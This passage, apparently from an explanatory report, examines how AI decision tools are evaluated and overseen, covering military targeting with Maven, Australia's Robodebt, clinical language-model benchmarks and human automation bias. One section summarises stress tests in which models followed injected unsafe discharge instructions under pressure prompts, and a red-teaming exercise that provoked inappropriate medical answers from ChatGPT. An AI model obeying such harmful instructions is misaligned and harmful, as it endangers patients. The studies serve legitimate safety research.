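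| The software was not at fault | Manuals assign the check to users, and logs show that Maven displayed dates and warnings correctly | Trainers told users that Maven made the check, or Maven failed to pass on a warning |

The Pentagon could collect much of this from system logs and a rehearsal in which fresh teams review old entries. The rehearsal would have to use sites other than Minab, which everyone now knows about. The flawed process is the best-supported explanation so far for why the error survived. Separate reports describe bypassed warnings, missing civilian-harm reviewers and too little time. The evidence for misplaced trust in Maven comes from one news organisation's sources.

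Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the platform has already caught some anomalies, but this is limited evidence of how well it works without a count of the errors it missed.

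### Robodebt and the averaged wage

A record can also mislead when every number in it is correct. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It was automated but did not use machine learning. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided this income evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the scheme could raise a debt against the person.

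Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. The worker's annual income of A$20,800 averages A$800 a fortnight. Under simplified rules that cut the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, using this average produces an apparent overpayment of A$325 in every fortnight on benefits. The worker then receives a demand for A$4,225 despite owing nothing.

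Averaging annual income across fortnights would have been exactly right for someone who earned A$800 every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because their work is irregular or has stopped, so the method was least reliable for the people it assessed. An auditor who compared the annual totals with the tax office's files would have found no mistake. Joining the tax and benefit records caused further errors. If an employer appeared under different names in each, the system could count the same wages twice.

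Payslips and bank statements were better evidence. Officials had often obtained pay details from employers in the past, but Robodebt left recipients to supply them, sometimes years later, and used the average if they did not. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, showed that government lawyers had questioned the use of averages before the scheme began, so here, as at Minab, someone inside the institution had seen the problem years before the harm became public.

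### Checking records before relying on them

An assessor can ask the same questions about each important field in a record, whatever kind of tool uses it.

| | Blood pressure on a ward | Minab target entry | Robodebt earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the value | A nurse's reading | An old classification of the building | Annual income divided by 26 |
| How it can mislead | The patient has got worse since | The building has become a school | The person's earnings varied |
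| What could contradict it | The patient at the bedside | The 2019 remarks, newer images, the school's website | Payslips and bank statements |
| Who had to notice | The doctor | Unclear, and some staff expected Maven to | The recipient |

A value's age should be counted from the date someone last confirmed it against the real world. Many systems store the date someone last opened or saved the file. That date would have been misleading at Minab, where staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. How old a value can safely be depends on how fast it changes and how much harm a mistake would do. A blood pressure reading may be out of date within the hour. A runway will still be there after five years, but a building beside it may have a new use.

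The assessor can find unconnected sources by asking staff where they record information that the main system has no place for. The assessor can then have someone check a random sample of records, each against a source that did not supply it. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 200 records contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size), or 15 wrong entries on a list of 1,000.

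Software can do part of this work continuously. Bloomberg's June account mentions an automatic comparison of targets with public websites such as Google Maps. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are civilian, and that the comparison flags eight of them along with 50 of the other 990. Only 14% of the flags are correct, but the check finds most of the errors, and a person can examine the 58 flagged sites in a few days. A person should make the final judgement because an enemy could mark a barracks as a school on a public map. Other checks are still needed because the comparison misses two civilian sites, especially for places with little presence online.

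The assessor also needs the name of a person who must act when records conflict and who has the time and authority to stop the decision. The assessor can test this arrangement by putting some outdated or conflicting records into a rehearsal and counting how many reach final approval. If staff click past alerts about old data, the organisation can require a recheck or a signed reason before the case moves on. Someone must also correct the original record. Maven cannot correct records in the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World, so an analyst who removes a school from one strike list still has to get the database entry changed before another team draws up the next list.

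## Tools built on general-purpose language models

A tool built on a large language model accepts almost any text, whereas a sepsis model takes a fixed set of inputs and estimates one risk. One doctor may ask the tool to summarize a patient's heart disease, and another may ask for help with a drug dose. The tool's developer usually builds it on another company's model. That company rarely discloses all the text used to train the model, and it can replace the model with a new version. Answers to the same question also vary between runs, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. These differences make it harder to know which future uses a test result applies to.

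### Use without fixed limits

A hospital can check whether its patients resemble those a sepsis model was trained on, because the same measurements describe both groups. There is no equally clear way to define whether a question falls inside a language model's training distribution. The training text is largely unknown, and a small addition can make a familiar question hard. For example, a routine question about a blood thinner becomes hard if the patient is pregnant.

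Mukundan and colleagues point to a further difficulty. Anyone can write down a probability distribution over all possible questions, but that does not show that real users' questions will follow it. In a conversation, the questions also depend on the tool. If x₁ is a user's first message, y₁ the reply and x₂ the user's next message, then

P(x₁, y₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(y₁|x₁) × P(x₂|x₁, y₁)

The middle term describes the language model. A new version that replies differently will receive different follow-up messages, even from the same users with the same problems. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark average does not guarantee performance in the intended use unless someone can justify the assumptions that connect the test questions to future ones.

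A narrow workflow makes those assumptions easier to defend. For example, a hospital might approve a tool only for summarising emergency visits, with fixed instructions and no free-form questions, and test it on a random sample of past visits. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces and model versions. If a tool's use isn't limited in this way, they think tests on chosen scenarios can support only narrower claims.

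Even a narrow task needs its own measures of error. A summary that turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy" reads well and is mostly accurate, but it changes the patient's future treatment. In an evaluation cited by Mukundan and colleagues, 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The average potential harm was low, which an overall error count would not have shown.

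### Variation between runs and versions

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, tested whether 20 models would follow instructions that could harm a patient. The researchers took 100 discharge recommendations that clinicians had written for real patients and added a later request that contradicted each one. In one case, the record called for blood tests and a follow-up visit within a week, and the added request was to arrange neither, to reduce workload. Another 501 cases were invented variations on 50 templates. The researchers put every question to each model ten times, and the model had to choose one of four actions, two of them potentially harmful.

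Some prompts were neutral, while others applied pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else was responsible. Many also included a short reminder to verify or escalate any request that conflicted with policy or patient safety.

| Share of harmful choices | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Cases based on real discharge records | 46.6% | 24.5% |
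| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The bottom row depends heavily on the mix of cases, because there were five invented cases for each real one. With equal numbers of both, the same models would have averaged about 29% without the reminder and 16% with it. Pressure had less effect than the study's title implies. In the discharge cases without a reminder, models made harmful choices 44.4% of the time under neutral wording and at most 48.6% under pressure.

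The results do not measure injuries or how often a hospital's own product would give harmful advice. Omar and colleagues tested the models outside any deployed system and did not give clinicians the same cases, so it is unknown whether clinicians would have refused more often than the models. According to Market Business News, they call the work a proof of concept in the version published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026 and do not estimate clinical risk. The news report describes the models as open-weight, meaning that others can obtain and run them, but according to the March preprint, some were proprietary.

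In 80.4% of the groups of ten matching runs, the model chose the same category of action every time. Those answers could still be unsafe, because a model can make the same harmful choice ten times. In the other groups the category varied, sometimes between safe and harmful. If a tool gives an unsafe answer to a question one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and ten runs have a 35% chance. An assessor would need 29 runs to be 95% sure of seeing the unsafe answer at least once.

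Updating a model also changes its answers, sometimes for the worse. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, students and technical staff tried to provoke bad answers to clinical questions. Of 376 prompts, 25.8% drew an inappropriate response from GPT-3.5, 16.0% from GPT-4 and 20.4% from the later GPT-4o. Among the responses that had been appropriate with GPT-3.5, 21.5% were inappropriate in updated models. A clinic that tested the old version on its most common questions could therefore find that an update made some of the answers inappropriate, even if it reduced the overall share of inappropriate answers.

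### Exam scores and real users

Language models achieve near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But exam questions include the relevant facts and have agreed answers, whereas users have to decide which facts to mention and what to do with the reply.

Models can score lower when a test departs from the exam format. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most models matched physicians in judging whether patients in standard cases needed to be seen in person, but their recommendations shifted when the researchers made superficial changes to how patients presented. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on topics such as privacy, fairness and resistance to false information. All 16 models tested scored lower on these than on conventional medical questions.

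The models scored worst on racial equity, averaging 0.11. A model counted as equitable if its prediction of a patient's costs or risk of death stayed the same when only the patient's race changed. This standard is debatable for costs, because a forecast that changes with race may accurately reflect the spending gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

The most informative comparison of exams with real use is a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers published their plan for the human experiment in advance. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios, choose between five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or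 Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and trusted websites.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | Relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
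| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using a model, and it named one in a little under half of its answers. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants using them were right at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information, and supplied more in only seven of those. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

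More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked from the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The researchers scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and some scores above 80% corresponded to success rates below 20% among participants. They also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of the participants, so they did not help identify the difficult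 scenarios either.

The participants were members of the public who were not ill. A nurse knows better which symptoms to mention, and a doctor can more easily recognise the right diagnosis in a list, so the study does not measure how well these models support professionals. It still gives good reason to doubt any claim of fitness based only on exams or simulated users.

### A benchmark of clinical harm

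A more relevant test for professionals would use the questions they ask and measure the harm the answers could cause. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built such a benchmark from 100 written consultations in which primary-care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice. The current version covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, with automated tests from May and June 2026.

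For each case, three doctors rated possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. The tools' advice contained potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools made fewer of these errors than the general-purpose models.

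Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A doctor can check every recommendation on the screen, find them all sound, and still miss a test that the tool failed to suggest. All the models also did worse when doctors changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

These rates describe what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan. Software graded the answers. It agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice, but this is a weak comparison because the patient's own doctor would have done something.

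Wu and colleagues also tested some products by hand through their ordinary user interfaces. Every product with both results scored lower by hand than in the automated test. The two sets of tests ran at slightly different times, so an update may explain part of the gap, but a hospital should still test the version its staff will see. High average agreement with guidelines is also not enough to show that a tool is safe. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which a tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters.

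### Which answers clinicians reject

Once a tool is in use, user ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes et al., 2026) studied a language-model tool inside the electronic health records of an academic medical centre. Staff had 74,729 interactions with the tool between September 2025 and April 2026, and rated 1,196 of them (1.6%) thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Removing follow-up questions, incomplete entries and test queries left 878 rated questions.

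One simple model predicts, before a language-model tool answers a question, whether the user will reject the answer. It uses the content of the question, the user's job and department, and which of two language models will reply. On new questions asked over 19 weeks, it had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.62 for a version that used only the question.

A hospital could use the predictions in different ways depending on the threshold.

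| Threshold | Rejected answers flagged | Accepted answers flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 22 of 168 | 3 of 259 | 88% |
| Middle | 138 of 168 | 125 of 259 | 52% |
| Low | 167 of 168 | 248 of 259 | 40% |

If the tool declined to answer questions flagged at the high threshold, it would rarely withhold an answer the user wanted, but it would still give most of the answers that users reject. Unell and colleagues suggest using the low threshold for warnings or extra checks. But that threshold flags 97% of questions, and users reject the answers to flagged questions about as often as they reject answers in general (39%), so staff would learn almost nothing from a warning.

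Predicting that users will reject an answer is different from predicting that it is wrong, because users can reject a correct answer for being too long or accept a wrong one because it is persuasive. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker. Nurse practitioners may have needed only an overview, as Unell and colleagues suggest, or they may have overlooked similar faults. The ratings do not show which explanation is correct.

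The people who rate answers are also not typical of the tool's users. Trainee doctors used the tool often but rarely rated it, whereas nurses rated it more than most. The predictions could still help a hospital find departments where the tool is not meeting people's needs. Measuring how often accepted answers are wrong would require checking a random sample of them against patients' records.

### Evidence from older models

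Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Models far stronger than GPT-4o are now in use, so the study describes tools that few people would choose today. Faster publication keeps findings current only until the tools change. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai researchers raise safety concerns about ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a study published within two months of the consumer tool's launch. In 960 test conversations, the tool underestimated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. The researchers cautioned that updates may change its performance.

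The case for discounting old results is strongest for error rates, which depend on the models and prompts tested. The share of harmful choices in the Mount Sinai test was measured on 20 models with one set of prompts, and the range of results in Wu and colleagues' benchmark shows how much the choice of model matters. A safety reminder reduced harmful choices in 19 of the 20 Mount Sinai models, but similar instructions had limited and inconsistent effects on MedGuard, so that benefit may not carry over either.

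Findings about how people and models interact are more likely to hold as models improve. The models in the public-advice study named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on their own, so more medical knowledge could have added only about five percentage points. Most of the loss happened in the conversation. The models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so a more knowledgeable model could make a larger difference there.

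A newer model might improve the conversation by questioning the user as a doctor would. It might also read the patient's record instead of relying on the user's description, although it would then depend on the record being correct. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 US generalist physicians worked through six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4o. The physicians wrote better plans with AI than with conventional resources, whereas the members of the public had gained nothing. But physicians using AI still scored below leading models working alone, and often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

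Unlike the older model, this newer model did help its users, who were experts, but there was still a gap between how the model performed alone and how people performed with it. The two studies also differ in their users, tasks and scoring, so comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement came from the model. A trial that gave old and new models to similar users on the same cases could show this.

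Retesting a model alone is much quicker than repeating a trial. Bean and colleagues needed 600 answers per model for each of their two questions. Software can now generate and score those answers in hours, whereas collecting the human responses took almost eight weeks. An organisation can therefore rerun the automated part after every update. A drop in the score would be good reason to suspend the tool, but a rise would not show that its users make better decisions.

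## How people use and misuse the advice

Hospitals, public agencies and armed forces often defend an imperfect tool on the grounds that a person reviews its advice. The argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer has relevant information that the tool lacks.
2. The reviewer can tell good advice from bad.
3. The reviewer has time to check.
4. The reviewer is free to disagree.

If all four premises are true, the reviewer should catch many of the tool's errors, but one false premise can be enough to make the argument fail. At Minab, for example, extra reviewers could not help as long as they relied on the same outdated entry as the software.

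### Information that reviewers do not use

People can have information that contradicts a tool and still follow the tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician imagined treating a fictitious disease with an unproven drug and saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

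The labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
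| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians followed the labels and ended up believing them. In the second, they also concluded that a useless drug worked. Their own choices made the truth harder to see, because they gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the other 30, and so saw roughly 16 treated patients recover in one group and eight in the other. They could have noticed that the drug made no difference only by comparing recovery rates, including the rate among untreated patients.

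Some deference was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept this but argue that the physicians' effectiveness ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they had just seen. A doctor on a real ward has more grounds for doubting a label, but usually gets slower and less complete feedback.

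### Telling good advice from bad

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the main threat to the second premise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a well-known demonstration, a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

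| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Tools in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. If one suggestion in 50 were wrong and these radiologists responded the same way, their overall accuracy would be 81.6%, almost as high as with perfect advice. That average would hide how poorly they did when the suggestion was wrong, which is when the patient most needed a reviewer.

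*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes a much larger test, which engineers at the university ran with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant studied ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They had no AI help in some cases, while in others the software added a predicted chance of an emergency, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

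*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well participants' concern separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that, without AI, they rated their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A 60% gain would widen the gap from 3 points to 4.8, a 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would leave participants slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

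The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, so the participants had the knowledge to correct it. Follow-up analyses suggested that they were still trying to assess the patients themselves but did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. Only 12 participants were licensed, so the findings apply more to students than to experienced nurses.

A missing alert can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests readers took the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

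Training does not reliably prevent such mistakes. In a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

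### When a person and a tool do better together

A reviewer who catches errors may also overrule good advice. Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. The reviewer fixes 40 cases and spoils 45, so the tool would have done better alone. If the tool were right in only 700 cases, the same reviewer would fix 120 and spoil 35. For a tool with accuracy *a*, review raises the number of correct decisions only if

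(1 − *a*) × share of errors caught > *a* × share of correct answers overruled

A better tool needs a more discerning reviewer. Experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis.

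| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat the better of the two when that was the human (+0.46) and did worse when it was the AI (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

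The 2026 figures need some caution because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Just 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can predict what will happen in a particular hospital.

Such evidence has led some people to question human oversight itself. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a medical journal article, co-written by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, which argues that keeping humans in the loop may ultimately worsen care. The averages lend this some support, but they do not weigh errors by the harm they cause. A reviewer who wrongly changes 45 minor recommendations but prevents 40 serious injuries makes the tool safer while lowering its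 accuracy. Where the law requires a person to decide, the practical comparison is between that person working with the AI and working unaided, which on average favours using the AI.

### Time to check and freedom to disagree

Checking an AI tool's advice takes time that the tool was often supposed to save. In the ward example at the start, 115 alerts led to 18 ill patients. If each check takes ten minutes, staff spend 19 hours on the alerts, 16 of them on false alarms. Good advice also takes time to read. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found that an AI assistant made consultations 10.7% longer, so a day with room for 30 unaided consultations would have room for 27. Staffing therefore affects whether advice is actually checked. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports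 that nurses in California and New York City have demonstrated against unregulated algorithms, arguing that hospitals invest in AI while understaffing bedside care.

Rules can protect the freedom to disagree with AI advice. In February 2026, Brazil's medical council approved a resolution that leaves the final decision with the doctor, forbids anyone to punish a doctor for rejecting an algorithm's advice, and bars institutions from setting targets that override clinical judgement. GZH's *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (2026), a newspaper column, welcomes the resolution but observes that the right to disagree does not give doctors the skill to do it well.

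Legal risk can push doctors towards either following or rejecting a system's advice. Sánchez points out that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. One suggested safeguard is for clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected the advice, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. An organisation could then see how often staff disagree with the tool. If they almost never do, the organisation should check whether the tool is excellent or the review is a formality.

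### Alerts that people learn to ignore

Staff can also trust a tool too little, especially after many false alarms. Nurses interviewed for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* said that existing alerts already caused alarm fatigue and that staff would probably ignore more of them unless they were highly valuable. Interviews cannot measure how many alerts staff ignore, but a run of false alarms could lead staff to form the habit. If 5% of alerts are correct, there is a 60% chance that a nurse's first ten are all false, and if 16% are correct, the chance is 18%.

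Once staff stop distinguishing between alerts, they miss true warnings along with false ones. If a tool flags 60% of ill patients and staff respond to a random half of its alerts, they act on only 30% of ill patients. A higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but staff may take the lack of an alert as a sign that an ill patient the tool missed is well.

Correct advice can also fail because it is surprising. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes contradicting them, and that physicians do not know how to use advice that conflicts with what they believe. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have gained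 so little because they dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test this explanation. If it is right, a general warning to distrust AI would make the problem worse.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on a tool for long enough may lose the skill needed to check it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. During colonoscopies, these doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Their four centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. Sánchez reports that they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

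The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes could explain the fall. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, and may have paid less attention to each. A Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, gives a detection rate of 25.3% for examinations with AI. If this is right, the doctors detected adenomas less often with AI than they had before it was introduced. Randomised trials have shown such software raising detection, in one case from 40.4% to 54.8%, so something besides lost skill had probably changed, such as the mix of patients. Another research group studied endoscopists using AI and reported no loss of skill.

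A better study would follow centres without the software over the same months. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a reason to measure skill rather than proof that it declines. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Experts also disagree about how much such a loss would matter. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that many technologies have harmlessly made old skills obsolete. Few doctors could now examine a heart without a stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, considers AI different because its performance can change as the world changes, so people have to supervise it long term. Ahmad's point is decisive wherever a tool's safety depends on the person reviewing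 its output. A hospital could guard against the loss by having doctors regularly perform examinations without AI and tracking the results, much as pilots practise skills that the autopilot usually makes unnecessary.

### Changing how a tool presents its advice

Developers often add explanations, hoping to help users spot errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

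| Output | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a brief reason | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. The list did much worse on this measure, perhaps because five named options look complete. For the list, the last column counts only the top diagnosis. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.

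Part of the advantage came from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not, a difference of one case in 20. Among cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. The radiologists had no time limit, and GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group.

Other evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit, whereas the 2026 one linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, simple explanations influenced prescriptions no more than the AI's advice alone. The doctors' opinions of the explanations did not match how much the explanations influenced them, so a user survey is a poor test of that influence. Expertise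 may matter more. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. They suggest that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a novice may treat it as further evidence that the advice is right.

Another remedy is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the advice. This preserves an independent opinion and lets the organisation count how often the advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Asking for a judgement first may therefore weaken the effect of good advice as well as bad. It makes the most sense where people are usually better than the tool, or where following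 a wrong recommendation would do exceptional harm.

A tool can also show evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. In the Ohio State study, annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, with smaller gains and smaller losses. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, because participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Colonoscopy software is more promising, since the doctor can immediately look at the marked spot. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when checking is this easy.

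Dividing the work between people and AI may avoid some of these problems. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results when each handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments might explain the difference. For example, software could measure a tumour while a doctor decides on treatment, so that neither repeats what the other does better.

### Laboratory tests and real work

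Many of these findings come from experiments in which a participant receives an answer and accepts or rejects it. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that clinical work is rarely like this. A doctor may adopt part of a recommendation, see it only after placing an order, or use it to explain a decision to a colleague. A wrong diagnosis may even prompt a test that reveals the right one, and an experiment that stopped at the diagnosis would miss this benefit.

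The objection applies strongly to the studies using a fictitious disease and invented mammogram ratings, which can show that people are susceptible to bad advice but not how often it harms patients. The objection does not show that people catch more errors at work, since interruptions and tired staff on real wards could make review worse than in a quiet experiment. Sivaraman and colleagues would still measure reliance where it is relevant, but within realistic tasks and alongside the clinician's wider goals.

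It is hard to test whether people catch a tool's errors without making those errors artificially common. A tester needs around 100 independent cases of wrong advice to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of errors that people catch. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time would take 5,000 cases to produce that many, so testers have to plant errors or select cases where the tool fails. They can then report the results for right and wrong advice separately, and use the tool's real error rate to estimate the overall effect.

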